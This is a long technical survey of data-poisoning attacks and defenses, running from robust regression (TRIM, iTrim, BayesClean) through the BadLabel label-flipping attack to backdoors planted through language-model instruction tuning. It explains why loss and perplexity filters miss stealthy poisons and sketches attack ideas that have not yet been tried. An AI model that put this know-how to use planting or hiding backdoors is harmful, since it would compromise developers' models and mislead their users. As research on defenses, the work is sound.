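These results are excellent, but the attacker didn't know about TRIM. The attack's gradient moves each poison's y further from the clean line, since that pulls hardest on an undefended model. Most of the strongest versions also start with y at the opposite end of its range. Both choices give the poisons large residuals, and TRIM removes points with large residuals. The experiments also gave TRIM the true number of poisons, which a real defender wouldn't know.

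### Guessing the poison rate

Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, tested how TRIM performs when the defender has to guess the poisoning rate. They poisoned three datasets at a rate of 4% and ran TRIM with guesses from 0% to 10%. Test error was lowest when the guess was right. Guessing too low left poisoned points in the training data, and guessing too high made TRIM discard useful clean points.

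Their remedy, iTrim, runs TRIM with several guesses of the number of poisoned points and compares the training loss. While poisons remain, removing more points lowers the loss sharply. Once they are gone, the loss barely changes, so iTrim picks the first guess at which the loss levels off. The defender can't choose the guess with the lowest training loss, because discarding more points nearly always lowers it. The defender also can't check the guess on held-out data, because those data may contain poisons too.

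Müller and colleagues compared TRIM and iTrim on 26 datasets with seven kinds of regression model. They set TRIM's assumed poison rate to 14% throughout, while iTrim searched for the rate between 0% and 14%. iTrim did better, especially when the true rate was much lower than 14%. On the Warfarin data, 2% poison raised the median model's average dose error from 8.49 to 11.07, and iTrim brought it back to 8.51. Fifty-nine contributors supplied those data, so one of them alone could have poisoned roughly 2%.

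The attack in these tests, called Flip, makes the search easy. It takes examples with very high or very low y and moves y to the opposite extreme, without knowing the model or the defense. Removing these points lowers the training loss by several orders of magnitude. Removing poisons with ordinary residuals would cause no such drop, so iTrim might remove nothing. Huber regression needed no guess and performed well here, with an error of 8.46 compared with 8.40 on clean data, so its poor results in the original tests also depended on the attack.

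### Many small samples instead of one large one

Another way to avoid TRIM's bad starts is to fit the first line to only a few points. *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) does this in a defense called Proda, which draws many random groups of γ points and fits a line to each. It then refits each line to the n points nearest to it and keeps the set with the lowest error. On the five points above, six of the ten possible pairs are clean. Each clean pair gives y = x and leads to the four clean points with zero error, so Proda would drop the poisoned point.

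The cost rises quickly with the size of the groups. If q is the poison rate, the chance that a group contains no poison is (1 − q)^γ. To make the risk that every group contains one no greater than 1 in 100,000, the defender needs

$$\beta=\frac{\ln(10^{-5})}{\ln\!\big(1-(1-q)^{\gamma}\big)}$$

groups. With 20% poison, that is 38 groups of six points, but about 807,000 groups of 50. A group must also contain more points than the data have features. The full house-price data have 275 features, which would require more than 10²⁷ groups. Wen and colleagues kept between three and eight features per dataset in their tests of the defense.

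They present Proda as an improvement on TRIM mainly because Proda's running time has a known limit, whereas TRIM could in principle work through an exponential number of subsets. But they don't show a dataset on which TRIM does so. They estimate that TRIM takes 0.021 seconds on average, while Proda takes 0.037 seconds with groups of six and 807 seconds with groups of 50.

Nopt, the attack by Wen and colleagues, is little evidence about either defense. They did not design it against TRIM. It targets ordinary regression with poisons that maximize the loss on the whole training set, poisons included, whereas the attack of Jagielski and colleagues maximizes the loss on clean data. The comparison between the two attacks also uses the error on the poisoned training set, which rises even if the model merely fits the poisons badly. On bicycle rental data, with 20% poison and no regularization, Nopt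 reached an error of 0.16 and the older attack 0.04. The error on clean data was 0.015. A model that fitted the clean points equally well, but had an average squared error of 0.74 on the poisons, would also score 0.16. The min-max attack without decoy parameters had the same weakness in the spam experiments.

The scores for the defenses have the opposite problem, because Wen and colleagues measured them on the points each defense kept. TRIM and Proda usually scored better than a model trained on clean data, and Proda's error on the bicycle data was around 10⁻¹⁹, almost a perfect fit. A low error on the kept points doesn't mean the model predicts well. In the five-point example, the bad line has an error of 0.15 on the points TRIM kept and 0.46 on the clean ones.

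This also explains a disagreement about how to guess the poison rate. Wen and colleagues recommend assuming a rate higher than any realistic one, because a low guess did much worse in their tests. At a true rate of 20%, a guess of 10% gave an error of 0.075 on the house prices, against 0.005 for the right guess. High guesses looked harmless, but the score ignored discarded points, so it couldn't show any harm from discarding clean ones. The results of Müller and colleagues are the better guide because they were measured on test data.

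### Poisons that stay near the clean data

None of these attacks tried to keep residuals small. An early argument that low-residual poison would defeat TRIM came from research on databases. *The Price of Tailoring the Index to Your Data* (2020) studies database indexes that use linear regression to predict where a key, such as a salary, sits in a sorted list. The attacker inserts keys where genuine ones are dense, and each new key shifts the position of every later one. On real salary data, the attack multiplied the index's error by 4 to 24. The researchers expected that TRIM could not remove the inserted keys without also removing many genuine ones, but they did not test this.

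*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* turns closeness to the clean data into part of the attacker's goal. The attacker chooses a number α between 0 and 1 and solves

$$\max_{D_p}\ \alpha\,L(D_{\text{val}};\theta^{*})-(1-\alpha)\,R(D_p)$$

where θ* is the model trained on clean and poisoned data together, D_val is a clean validation set, and R is the risk of detection. At α = 1 the attacker cares only about damage, and at α = 0.1 mostly about staying hidden.

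The obvious choice for R would be the poisons' loss under the clean model, but that draws them onto the clean line, where they do nothing. The researchers instead shift the clean line up and down by σ, the typical size of a clean residual, and multiply the poisons' losses under the two shifted lines. For a single poison at distance r from the clean line, R is proportional to

$$(r-\sigma)^2(r+\sigma)^2=(r^2-\sigma^2)^2$$

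With σ = 1, this is 1 on the line, 0 at a distance of 1, 9 at a distance of 2 and 64 at a distance of 3. The safest place for a poison is therefore one typical residual away from the line. If the clean residuals follow a bell curve, about a third of the clean points are at least that far out. A group of poisons can also have zero risk if they all lie on the same shifted line, where each looks ordinary but the group pulls the model to one side.

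Koh and colleagues used decoy parameters to keep the loss low under the model that the attack would produce. Here the attacker measures the risk under the clean model, so doesn't have to predict the defended model. If the poisons pull the line toward themselves, their residuals shrink further.

The two parts of the goal can differ greatly in size, so the method rescales both. Without this step, in a small artificial example, the poisons jumped straight from extreme outliers at α = 1 to points among the clean data at α = 0.6. To improve the poisons, the attacker simulates 30 to 100 training steps and works backwards through them to find how each poison's x and y affect the goal. The attacker optimizes the poisons in batches, fixing each batch before starting the next.

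### Which defenses the attack passed

The researchers tested the poisons against TRIM, Huber regression and SEVER, which looks for points with unusually large gradients along the direction in which gradients vary most. They used data on loans, heart disease, Boston house prices and the energy use of appliances, with up to 45% poison. They have in mind data from sensors made by a few suppliers, where one vulnerability could expose many devices. Rates this high would be unrealistic for crowdsourced data.

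When the attacker cared mostly about hiding, most of the defenses gave a higher test error than no defense at all. Even at α = 1, some defenses helped only at low poison rates, for instance below 15%, and did harm at higher rates. Small neural networks gave similar results, though on the loan data the defenses did worse with neural networks than with linear regression. Hiding also weakened the attack, since the test error without a defense was lower at smaller values of α.

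Some of this failure comes from how the researchers set up the defenses. Some defenses need a preset number of points to reject, and the researchers set it to 40% of the data at every poison rate because their attacks went up to 45% poison. At 5% poison, a defender who discards 40 points out of 100 loses at least 35 clean ones, which can hurt the model even if the 40 include all the poison. At low poison rates, these tests therefore can't separate the effect of the hidden poisons from the effect of discarding too many points.

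A separate artificial example avoids this problem by giving TRIM the exact number of poisons. TRIM still began to keep some of them once the poisoning rate reached about 24%. The researchers attribute this to the number of poisons, which move the line so far that clean points have residuals as large as the poisons' or larger. The same reversal happens in the five-point example, but there a single distant point moves the line.

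### BayesClean

The paper also proposes a defense, BayesClean, that needs no guess about the poison rate. It fits a Bayesian linear regression, which gives each input x a predicted mean μ and a variance:

$$\sigma_*^2=\hat\beta^{-1}+x^{\top}\Sigma\,x$$

The first term is the estimated noise in the data. The second is the uncertainty about the line at x, where Σ describes the uncertainty in the weights. When poisons conflict with the clean data, the estimated noise rises and the band around the line widens. BayesClean accepts points within 0.5σ* of the mean, flags those up to 1.5σ* for inspection, and rejects the rest. These multiples are fixed, but the number of rejected points adapts to the data. In the experiments, the researchers rejected the flagged points too.

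BayesClean was competitive with the other defenses at low poison rates and better than most of them above roughly 20% to 30%, including against the stealthy attack. In the artificial example, it still filtered out the poisons at a 30% poison rate. DUTI also did well except on the Boston data, but it requires a small set of examples that the defender knows to be clean. Protecting neural networks was harder, and BayesClean sometimes made them worse.

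Its cutoff is strict. If the residuals follow a bell curve, about 62% of clean points lie more than half a standard deviation from the mean. As printed, the rule also accepts a point when |y| ≤ |μ + 0.5σ*|, which is not a symmetric band around the prediction μ. With μ = 2 and σ* = 1, it would accept any y between −2.5 and 2.5, including values more than four standard deviations below the prediction. If the experiments used this rule, an attacker who knew it could exploit this flaw directly.

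Even with a symmetric band, BayesClean would allow larger residuals where a point has the most leverage, because the uncertainty term grows as x moves away from the bulk of the data. On the five points above, with a nearly flat prior on the weights, (3,3) lies more than one predictive standard deviation from the line and the poison only about a third of one, so BayesClean would reject (3,3) and keep the poison. The researchers tested it only against attacks designed without the defense in mind, so its performance against poisons placed far out in x and close to the line is unknown.

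## BadLabel: wrong labels that a network learns before the right ones

Mislabeled training data are common even without an attacker, because companies take labels from search engines, image tags and hurried annotators. Neural networks that classify images usually learn correct labels before wrong ones, so many methods for training on mislabeled data (learning with noisy labels) treat a small loss early in training as a sign that a label is right. BadLabel, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2024, is an availability attack that changes only labels. It selects wrong labels for which a small early loss does not indicate a correct label.

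### Why correct labels usually come first

*ChronoSelect* (2025) traces the idea to the finding that deep networks learn simple patterns from correctly labeled examples before they memorize wrong labels.

If 60 of 100 similar photographs of cars receive a random wrong label from the other nine classes of CIFAR-10, 40 still have the label "car", while each wrong label occurs only about seven times. Early in training, the network can't distinguish these photographs, so it makes the same prediction for all of them. The prediction with the lowest average loss gives "car" a probability of 0.4 and every other class about 0.07. The loss is then 0.92 on the correct labels and 2.7 on the wrong ones, even though most of the labels are wrong.

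The gap in loss between correctly labeled and mislabeled examples closes later in training. According to *Mitigating Noisy Supervision Using Synthetic Samples with Soft Labels* (2024), correctly labeled examples dominate the gradient at first, but their share shrinks as the network fits them. The mislabeled examples then dominate it, and the network memorizes them one by one.

Networks tend to learn correct labels before wrong ones, but this order can fail even without an attacker. In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), networks learned wrong labels first on arithmetic tasks and handwritten digits, though they used the whole dataset for every update, whereas most training uses small batches. The loss gap between wrong and correct labels can also disappear. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) found that when an image is so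 degraded that a wrong label is plausible, the network fits that label as easily as a correct one.

### How DivideMix uses the loss

A well-known method built on the usual order comes from Li, Socher and Hoi (2020), in *DivideMix*. It starts with a warm-up, in which a network trains on all the labels for a few epochs (ten on CIFAR-10). The method then computes the loss of every example and fits two bell curves to the results, one for the low losses and one for the high. For an example with loss ℓ, the estimated probability that its label is correct is

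$$w=\frac{\pi_1\,\mathcal N(\ell;\mu_1,\sigma_1^2)}{\pi_1\,\mathcal N(\ell;\mu_1,\sigma_1^2)+\pi_2\,\mathcal N(\ell;\mu_2,\sigma_2^2)}$$

where 𝒩 is the height of a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², π is the share of examples under each curve, and curve 1 has the lower mean. Suppose the curves are equally large, with means of 0.2 and 0.8 and standard deviations of 0.15. An example with a loss of 0.4 then has a w of about 0.93. On CIFAR-10 the usual threshold is 0.5, so this example keeps its label.

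DivideMix removes the label of any example below the threshold but keeps the image. The network predicts a new label for the image and trains on that prediction, a technique called semi-supervised learning. This uses more of the data than trimming does. Labels above the threshold may still be wrong, so DivideMix replaces each one with a mixture that gives weight w to the original label and 1 − w to the network's own prediction.

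A network that sorts its own training data tends to reinforce its mistakes, because a wrong label that it accepts as correct will have an even lower loss next time. DivideMix therefore trains two networks with different random starts, and each one sorts the data for the other. This helps when the two make different mistakes.

Li, Socher and Hoi had already found that asymmetric noise upsets the sorting. In symmetric noise, a wrong label is equally likely to be any class, while in asymmetric noise the errors follow a pattern, such as deer labeled as horses. A network learns such a pattern quickly. With 40% asymmetric noise, most of the losses were close to zero after the warm-up, so the two curves could not separate the correct labels from the wrong ones. Their remedy penalizes overconfident predictions during the warm-up, which spreads the losses out again. This works if the correct labels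 still have somewhat lower losses than the wrong ones, but if the order has reversed, it makes DivideMix give the wrong labels an even higher probability of being correct.

### Robust loss functions

Other methods keep every label but change the loss so that badly fitted examples count for less. One of the best known is generalized cross-entropy. If p is the probability that the network gives to an example's label, the loss is

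$$\ell_q=\frac{1-p^{\,q}}{q},\qquad 0<q\le 1$$

Its gradient is the ordinary cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p^q, where p is the probability the network assigns to the given label. With q = 0.7, the gradient is 93% of the cross-entropy gradient when p is 0.9, but only 6% when p is 0.02.

A newer method, ANTIDOTE, is closer to trimmed loss (Birrell and Ebrahimi, 2025, *Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels*). It minimizes the loss over both the model and the training examples' weights, which must stay within a limited distance of equal. In one version, each example's weight is proportional to exp(−ℓ/λ), where ℓ is the example's loss and λ adjusts during training. With λ = 1, an example with a loss of 0.1 counts about 18 times as much as one with a loss of 3.

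They compared many such losses on CIFAR-10. The table gives the test accuracy of four of them and of ordinary cross-entropy. The asymmetric noise affects only five of the ten classes, so its column isn't directly comparable with the other two.

| Loss | 40% symmetric | 80% symmetric | 40% asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 58.5% | 19.0% | 75.3% |
| Generalized cross-entropy | 82.2% | 25.8% | 74.0% |
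| Symmetric cross-entropy | 79.5% | 25.9% | 75.0% |
| ε-softmax with mean absolute error | 85.9% | 59.0% | 78.9% |
| ANTIDOTE | 87.7% | 60.7% | 84.6% |

Generalized cross-entropy gains 24 points when the wrong labels are scattered, but nothing when 40% of them follow a pattern. It can discount only labels that the network fits badly, and the network soon fits a consistent error. ANTIDOTE does much better on this pattern, but it also gives the most weight to labels the network already fits.

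Birrell and Ebrahimi also prove that their method recovers the correct labels exactly under certain conditions. One condition is that every image has the same probability of keeping its correct label, and that the correct label is more likely than any wrong one. An attacker who chooses which images to mislabel breaks this condition, because those images have no chance of keeping their correct labels.

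### How BadLabel chooses what to flip

BadLabel adapts a label-flipping attack on ordinary classifiers. The attacker trains a network on the correctly labeled data and keeps a score for every pair of example and class, which changes over the training epochs. The score reflects how much the loss would rise if the example had that class as its label. With cross-entropy, moving label weight onto class c raises the loss at a rate of −log p_c, so the scores can be written, up to details of scaling, as

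$$s_{i,c}\ \leftarrow\ s_{i,c}+\alpha\,\log p_c(x_i;\theta_t)$$

Here p_c is the probability that the network assigns to class c for image x_i at epoch t, and α is a step size. Scores fall fastest for the classes with the lowest probability. At the end, the attacker selects the lowest scores and gives those images the corresponding labels, until the desired share of the dataset is mislabeled.

For a sharp photograph of an ordinary sedan, a network might give "truck" a probability of 0.02 and "frog" 0.0001. For a photograph of a boxy van half in shadow, it might give "truck" 0.3 and "frog" 0.01. The logarithms for "frog" are −9.2 and −4.6, so BadLabel relabels the sedan as a frog long before it changes the van's label. A careless human annotator would be more likely to label the van a truck.

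The attack therefore selects clear examples far from the boundary between classes. Adding up the scores over many epochs favors examples that the network classified correctly and confidently from early in training. These examples tend to resemble one another, and the least probable class for one clear sedan is likely to be the same for the next. This produces a dense group of similar images with the same wrong label.

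### High loss under one model, low loss under another

Labels chosen for their high loss end up with a low one because the attacker and the defender compute loss with different networks. The attacker uses a network trained on correct labels, which has learned that sedans are cars. The defender's network is trained on the altered labels and starts without having learned anything about sedans, so it can learn "sedans are frogs" as easily as "sedans are cars".

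In the earlier example, 60 of the 100 similar car photographs had wrong labels. If all 60 are labeled "frog" instead of being spread across nine wrong labels, the best shared prediction is 0.6 for "frog" and 0.4 for "car". The loss is still 0.92 on the correct labels but is now only 0.51 on the wrong ones, so the wrong labels now have the lower loss, although the amount of noise is the same.

When fewer than half of a class's labels are wrong, making the wrong labels consistent isn't enough for the network to learn them first, because "car" is still the most common label for cars. It then matters more which images are mislabeled. If an attacker mislabels clear images of sedans and leaves the correct labels on vans in shadow, the network can tell the two groups apart by appearance. It learns the wrong label for the sedans as a simple rule and takes longer to learn the vans, which are varied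 and ambiguous.

Koh and colleagues achieved the same reversal by requiring each poison to have a low loss under the decoy model. In BadLabel, the low loss comes from the consistency of the labels rather than from an explicit constraint, so the attacker doesn't need to predict the defender's final parameters. That makes the approach usable on neural networks.

### What happens to the defenses

Zhang and colleagues found that BadLabel makes the losses of correct and wrong labels indistinguishable. They tested 11 training algorithms, and existing methods for noisy labels proved vulnerable.

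In DivideMix, the damage can spread from one step to the next. By the end of the warm-up, the network has learned many of the wrong labels. If the two bell curves have almost merged, w is near 0.5 for most examples and the split is close to random. If the wrong labels have lower losses than the right ones, the clear sedans labeled "frog" go into the trusted set, and the correctly labeled vans lose their labels. The network learns from the trusted set to label cars "frog", then guesses labels for the vans. The second network doesn't help much, because both networks learn the same easy pattern and make the same mistake.

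Lim, Larson and Leach provide independent evidence that clustering does much of the work. Lim, Larson and Leach (2024), in *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise*, started from labels that 747 paid workers had given to CIFAR-10 images. For each label they estimated

$$\text{mem}=\Pr[\text{predicts } y\mid \text{trained with }(x,y)]-\Pr[\text{predicts } y\mid \text{trained without }(x,y)]$$

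A high value means the network has memorized that one example. The estimate comes from 1,500 networks, each trained without a random 30% of the examples under study. For some of the wrong human labels, both probabilities were above 0.6. The networks predicted the wrong label even when trained without that example, because they had learned the error from similar images. Many of these images lay close together in the feature space of CLIP, a network trained on 400 million images with captions.

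They then produced such errors artificially by picking random centers within each class and relabeling every image within a certain radius. They tested generalized cross-entropy, a two-network method called Co-teaching+, and several other methods on this clustered noise and on noise near the boundary between classes. Every method had lower accuracy on the clustered noise, and on CIFAR-10 the drop was between 4.5% and 9% at a noise rate of 35% and between 14% and 30% at 70%. The clusters had random positions and took the label of the nearest other class, so nobody had optimized them against a defense, whereas BadLabel chooses both the images and the labels.

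BadLabel has a weakness that tests of training algorithms don't measure. Its wrong labels are the least believable ones available, so a person checking a sample would immediately notice a sedan labeled as a frog. A network trained elsewhere on reliable data should also be able to detect them. Lim and colleagues use CLIP in a similar way. They mix each image's label with those of the 100 nearest images, hoping that the more distant neighbors have correct labels. This improved accuracy on their clustered noise by about 1% at the 35% rate. It may help less against BadLabel if the clusters are large. At a poison rate of 20%, CIFAR-10 would contain 10,000 wrong labels, or 1,000 per class if they were spread evenly, so a cluster could easily include all 100 of an image's neighbors.

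### Robust DivideMix

Zhang and colleagues' own defense, Robust DivideMix, tries to restore the gap in loss between wrong and correct labels. At each epoch, it perturbs the labels by one step in the direction that raises the loss, after which wrong labels have a higher loss than correct ones. The defender then selects a small set of examples whose labels are mostly correct and trains on the rest with semi-supervised learning, much as in DivideMix.

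A simplified version of the step shows how it can reverse the order. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the label is −log p_c for each class c, so a step of size η changes the loss to

$$\ell'=-\log p_y+\eta\sum_c(\log p_c)^2$$

The added term is large when the network is very confident, because some of the probabilities are then tiny. Suppose there are two classes and η is 0.1.

| Example | Probability of its label | Loss before | Loss after |
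|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label from BadLabel, learned early | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Correct label, learned slowly | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Wrong label from random noise | 0.05 | 3.00 | 3.89 |
| Correct label under random noise | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

In the first pair, the network is more confident about the wrong label, so the step raises the loss on that image above the loss on the other. In the second pair, the network is equally confident about the true class of both images, so the step adds the same amount to each loss and the original gap remains. A defender can therefore use one procedure for both kinds of noise without knowing which is present.

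Zhang and colleagues report that Robust DivideMix improves accuracy under various types of label noise, including BadLabel. However, they created BadLabel before the defense and without regard to it, and there appears to be no published attack designed against the defense. The calculation suggests that an attacker could try wrong labels that the network learns about as confidently as the correct ones, for example by also flipping the labels of some less typical images. The wrong and correct labels would then have similar losses before and after the step. How much damage such labels would still do is an open question.

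### Newer methods and older tests

Papers from 2025 and 2026 still mostly use standard noise. *Joint Asymmetric Loss for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2025) and *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) both report results on symmetric, asymmetric, instance-dependent and human noise. In instance-dependent noise, the chance of an error depends on the image. This is closer to BadLabel, but nobody chooses the errors to mislead a defense. Birrell and Ebrahimi mention attackers who alter labels as a reason for their method, but their main tests also use symmetric, asymmetric, human and other real-world noise. Good results on these tests are weak evidence of robustness to BadLabel, because in most of them the network still fits most of the correct labels first.

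*Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* presents FLORAL, a method that treats training as a game in which an attacker flips the most important labels and the model is adjusted to recover. FLORAL achieved higher robust accuracy than the other methods tested as the attacker's budget grew. It relies on kernel support vector machines, which draw curved boundaries between classes, and the flips in its training game target that kind of model. A network trained from scratch on BadLabel faces a different problem, because it may learn the wrong labels before any defense has a reliable model for judging them.

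## Language models: filtering out high-loss fine-tuning examples

Companies often train a language model further on written tasks paired with good answers, a step called instruction tuning. Many of these examples come from users or public collections, so outsiders can insert poisoned ones. The loss on an example is the average cross-entropy loss over the tokens (words or pieces of words) in its answer. A defender can rank examples by this loss, as with images, but the model may learn the wrong answers first, as with BadLabel.

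Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, tested a loss filter against a backdoor. The trigger was the phrase "James Bond", and the attacker wanted the model to judge any text containing it as positive. The training data came from ten sentiment and toxicity datasets of about 500 examples each. The attacker spread 100 poisoned examples, all negative texts about James Bond labeled "positive", across five of the datasets. On 13 classification tasks held out from training, a 3-billion-parameter model misclassified 92.8% of the negative texts that mentioned James Bond. Its ordinary test accuracy did not change.

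The attacker had no access to the victim's model, so they used a similar one to pick texts that it scored as strongly negative. Labeling these texts as positive gave them a high loss by design, which made them easier to filter out, much like the poisons placed far from the line in the first attacks on TRIM. A milder attack used correctly labeled texts that were only just positive and still reached 55.6%, but the filter results cover only the mislabeled poisons.

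### What the filter removed

As in the spam experiments, the defender removes the examples with the highest loss and retrains, but here the model that measures the loss trains for only two epochs. Wan and colleagues found half of the poisons among the 6.3% of examples with the highest loss. In a training set of about 5,000, that is roughly 315 examples, of which 50 are poisons and 265 are clean. Removing them and retraining reduced the misclassification rate from 92.8% to 35.2% and validation accuracy by 3.0%.

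Removing half of the poisons thus cut the attack's success by more than half, but the model still misclassified over a third of the negative texts. Wan and colleagues reduced this rate to 21.4% with a simpler defense, stopping training after two epochs without filtering, though validation accuracy was 4.5% lower than after ten epochs. A lower learning rate gave a misclassification rate of 29.9% but reduced accuracy by 8.0%.

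Filtering may discard more clean examples as the dataset grows. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) studied pretraining, the much larger first stage of training, and found that success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the data. An attack with 100 documents failed, while about 250 were enough for models of very different sizes. If fine-tuning works the same way, a defender with a million examples who removes the 6.3% with the highest loss discards 63,000 to remove perhaps a hundred poisoned ones. However, the filter only has to remove enough poisoned examples for the attack to fail.

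### The checkpoint problem

How well the filter works depends heavily on which checkpoint (saved version of the model) the defender uses to measure the loss. Wan and colleagues calculated, for three points in training, how much data the defender must remove to catch half of the poisons. The last column assumes 5,000 examples.

| Model that measures the loss | Share of data removed | Clean examples lost |
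|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 22.4% | about 1,070 |
| After two epochs | 6.3% | about 265 |
| After six epochs | 53.2% | about 2,610 |

Before fine-tuning, the model hasn't learned the tasks, so many clean examples also have a high loss. After six epochs, it has learned the poisons too, and the filter does slightly worse than removing examples at random, which would catch half of the poisons by discarding half of the data.

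The filter works well only in the window between these two points, and a defender can't locate it without knowing which examples are poisons. Validation accuracy is a poor guide because it was still higher after ten epochs than after two. A defender who chooses the most accurate checkpoint, as is usual, would probably choose one too late in training. The window may also differ between models, because larger models needed fewer epochs to learn the backdoor.

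A defender could plant some mislabeled examples of their own and pick the checkpoint at which these stand out most. This would help only if the model learns the attacker's poisons at about the same speed, and the attacker has a strong incentive to design poisons that the model learns at a different speed.

### Later tests of the same filter

Two later papers repeated the test, and the filter failed in both. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025) studied poisons that teach a model to refuse harmless questions about a chosen group or topic. They fine-tuned Llama-7B for six epochs on 10,000 examples, 1% of them poisoned. Removing the half of the data with the highest loss removed 48% of the poisoned examples, about as many as removing half at random would have.

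Al Mamun and colleagues suggest that the model learned these poisons easily because it already knew how to refuse. That is plausible, but they measured the loss after six epochs, when the filter had also stopped working on the James Bond poisons. The filter's results on the two sets of poisons are almost the same, so the late checkpoint alone could explain the failure.

Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, measured the loss after two epochs, which removes this objection. Their attacker offers training data that developers have a reason to use, because it raises a model's score on a popular benchmark, but the data also plants a backdoor. The poisons pair a trigger with a wrong answer, as in the 2023 attack. The experiments used small Qwen and Gemma models, with 3 and 4 billion parameters.

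The table gives the filter's performance as an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen poison has a higher score than a randomly chosen clean example. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The table also gives results for the perplexity of the inputs, a related measure of how unusual a text is.

| Task | Poison rate | AUROC, loss on the answer | AUROC, perplexity of the input |
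|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 5% | 0.029 | 0.414 |
| Sentiment of tweets | 10% | 0.000 | 0.098 |
| Harmless questions that models often refuse | 2% | 0.000 | 0.084 |

An AUROC of zero means that every poison had a lower loss than every clean example in the comparison. The filter would therefore have discarded clean data and kept the poisons. But a defender could easily exploit such a complete reversal, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that removing low-loss examples instead may help. Nothing suggests that they designed the poisons to have a low loss.

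In 2023, Wan and colleagues described poisons as outliers that take longer to learn than ordinary data. Several differences could explain why the order reversed. The newer models may learn a trigger faster. Two of the three poison rates were higher than the 2% or so in the James Bond experiments, and image backdoors also become easier to learn as the poison rate rises. The wrong answers were very uniform. On the third task, for example, the poisons teach the model to refuse, and a refusal is usually more predictable than a full answer to an open question. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, and Wu and colleagues ran each configuration only once.

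A defender who doesn't know the attack therefore can't tell which end of the ranking to remove. Removing both ends would discard about twice as much data.

### Perplexity does not need a checkpoint

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so an average loss of 2 corresponds to a perplexity of about 7.4. Defenders usually compute it with a model that was not trained on the poisoned data. This avoids the checkpoint problem, but the filter then detects text that is unusual in general, and it may miss a fluent sentence with a wrong label.

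Most of the recent tests found little or no useful difference in loss between poisoned and clean examples. *PoisonedParrot* (2025) reports that a filter strict enough to remove most of its poisons would also remove most of the clean data. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), which poisons the written reasoning that models learn from, a threshold that caught 15% of the poisons also discarded 18% of the clean examples.

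In other experiments, the poisoned data had lower perplexity than the clean data. *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025) measured an average perplexity of 7.8 for poisoned answers and 14.1 for clean ones. *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods* (2025) also found lower averages for poisoned inputs under three models. In the tweet experiment of Wu and colleagues, the median was 59 for poisoned inputs and 233 for clean ones. The trigger in that experiment was the topic of AI, so the gap may reflect how people write about AI more than the poisoning itself.

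Perplexity filters can still stop attacks that aren't designed to be stealthy. *Winter Soldier* (2025) describes pretraining poisons of this kind. A standard quality classifier rated all of them as low quality, and the paper concludes that this classifier and a perplexity filter could remove them.

*Thought-Transfer* didn't test a loss filter, but its results also bear on the checkpoint problem. Attack success and benchmark scores rose together during training and leveled off at around the same time. In the James Bond experiments, validation accuracy rose well before the backdoor took hold, and the filter relied on that delay. If a model learns the poison and the useful skill at the same pace, there may be no checkpoint at which the filter works.

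### Data that looks harmless example by example

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of data-level defenses, which inspect, filter or rewrite the data before training. Their attack uses seemingly unrelated examples to give a model a hidden preference for a chosen subject, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. The attack survived all 11 defenses, including some in which the defender knew exactly how it worked. In the main tests, no filter flagged more than 6% of the poisoned examples, close to the rate for clean data. Similar filters had caught every poisoned example in several older attacks.

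A classifier trained on examples from the same four attacks it had to stop stopped only one of them. Having another model rewrite every answer sometimes helped more than the "marginal reductions" the paper describes. GPT-4.1 Mini named Reagan as its favorite in 78% of answers after the defender removed a random tenth of the data, but in only 24% after the rewriting. But for the United Kingdom, the rate rose from 36% to 52%.

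None of the 11 defenses used loss or perplexity, so these results are only indirect evidence about loss filters. The attacker was also unusually powerful and poisoned every training example in most of the experiments. A filter that ranks examples against each other can't do much when none are clean. When Draganov and colleagues mixed in clean data, the attack's success depended on the proportion of poisoned examples rather than their number, unlike in the pretraining study. Adding clean data from a trusted source might therefore weaken this particular attack.

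Adding clean data can also make a poisoning attack work. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found poisons that did nothing on their own but created a backdoor once the training set also contained similar clean examples. In one experiment, the poisons were meant to make a model answer in German when the prompt contained a certain name. A model trained on 5,000 poisons alone never did this. With 100,000 clean examples added, it answered in German for 72% of the prompts with the name and none of those without it. Training longer on the poisons alone did not have this effect.

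Their explanation is that the poisons always contain both the task and the trigger, so the model can't learn from them alone which of the two goes with the behavior. Clean examples of the same task without the trigger show that the behavior goes with the trigger.

This is a problem for any defender who judges examples or batches separately. A company might train a test model on each supplier's data, find nothing wrong, and then create the backdoor by combining the batches. A loss filter can partly address this by scoring every example with a model trained on the full mixture. But it still accepts or rejects examples one at a time, and a loss measured on one supplier's batch may not hold for the mixture. Clarke and colleagues did not measure loss. Their experiments used two small language models and an image classifier, so it is unclear how common the effect is in larger models.

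### No test against an informed attacker

The poisons that got past the loss filter were apparently not designed to do so. There appears to be no published attack on a language model that deliberately keeps the loss of its poisons low, or merely ordinary, at the checkpoint where the defender measures it. Koh and colleagues built such an attack for linear models, but no comparable work shows how much damage one could do to a language model.

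*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), the nearest work, narrows the gap in loss between backdoored and clean examples so that the backdoor survives later fine-tuning on clean data. A smaller gap should also make the poisons harder to pick out by ranking examples by loss, though the method was not designed to pass a filter.

The correctly labeled James Bond poisons show roughly how much less effective an attack might be when its poisons are stealthier. With 100 poisons, they reached 55.6%, compared with 92.8% for mislabeled ones, and with 400 they reached 77.6%. Nobody has reported whether their loss is closer to that of clean data, but if it is, an attacker could close much of the gap by adding more of them.

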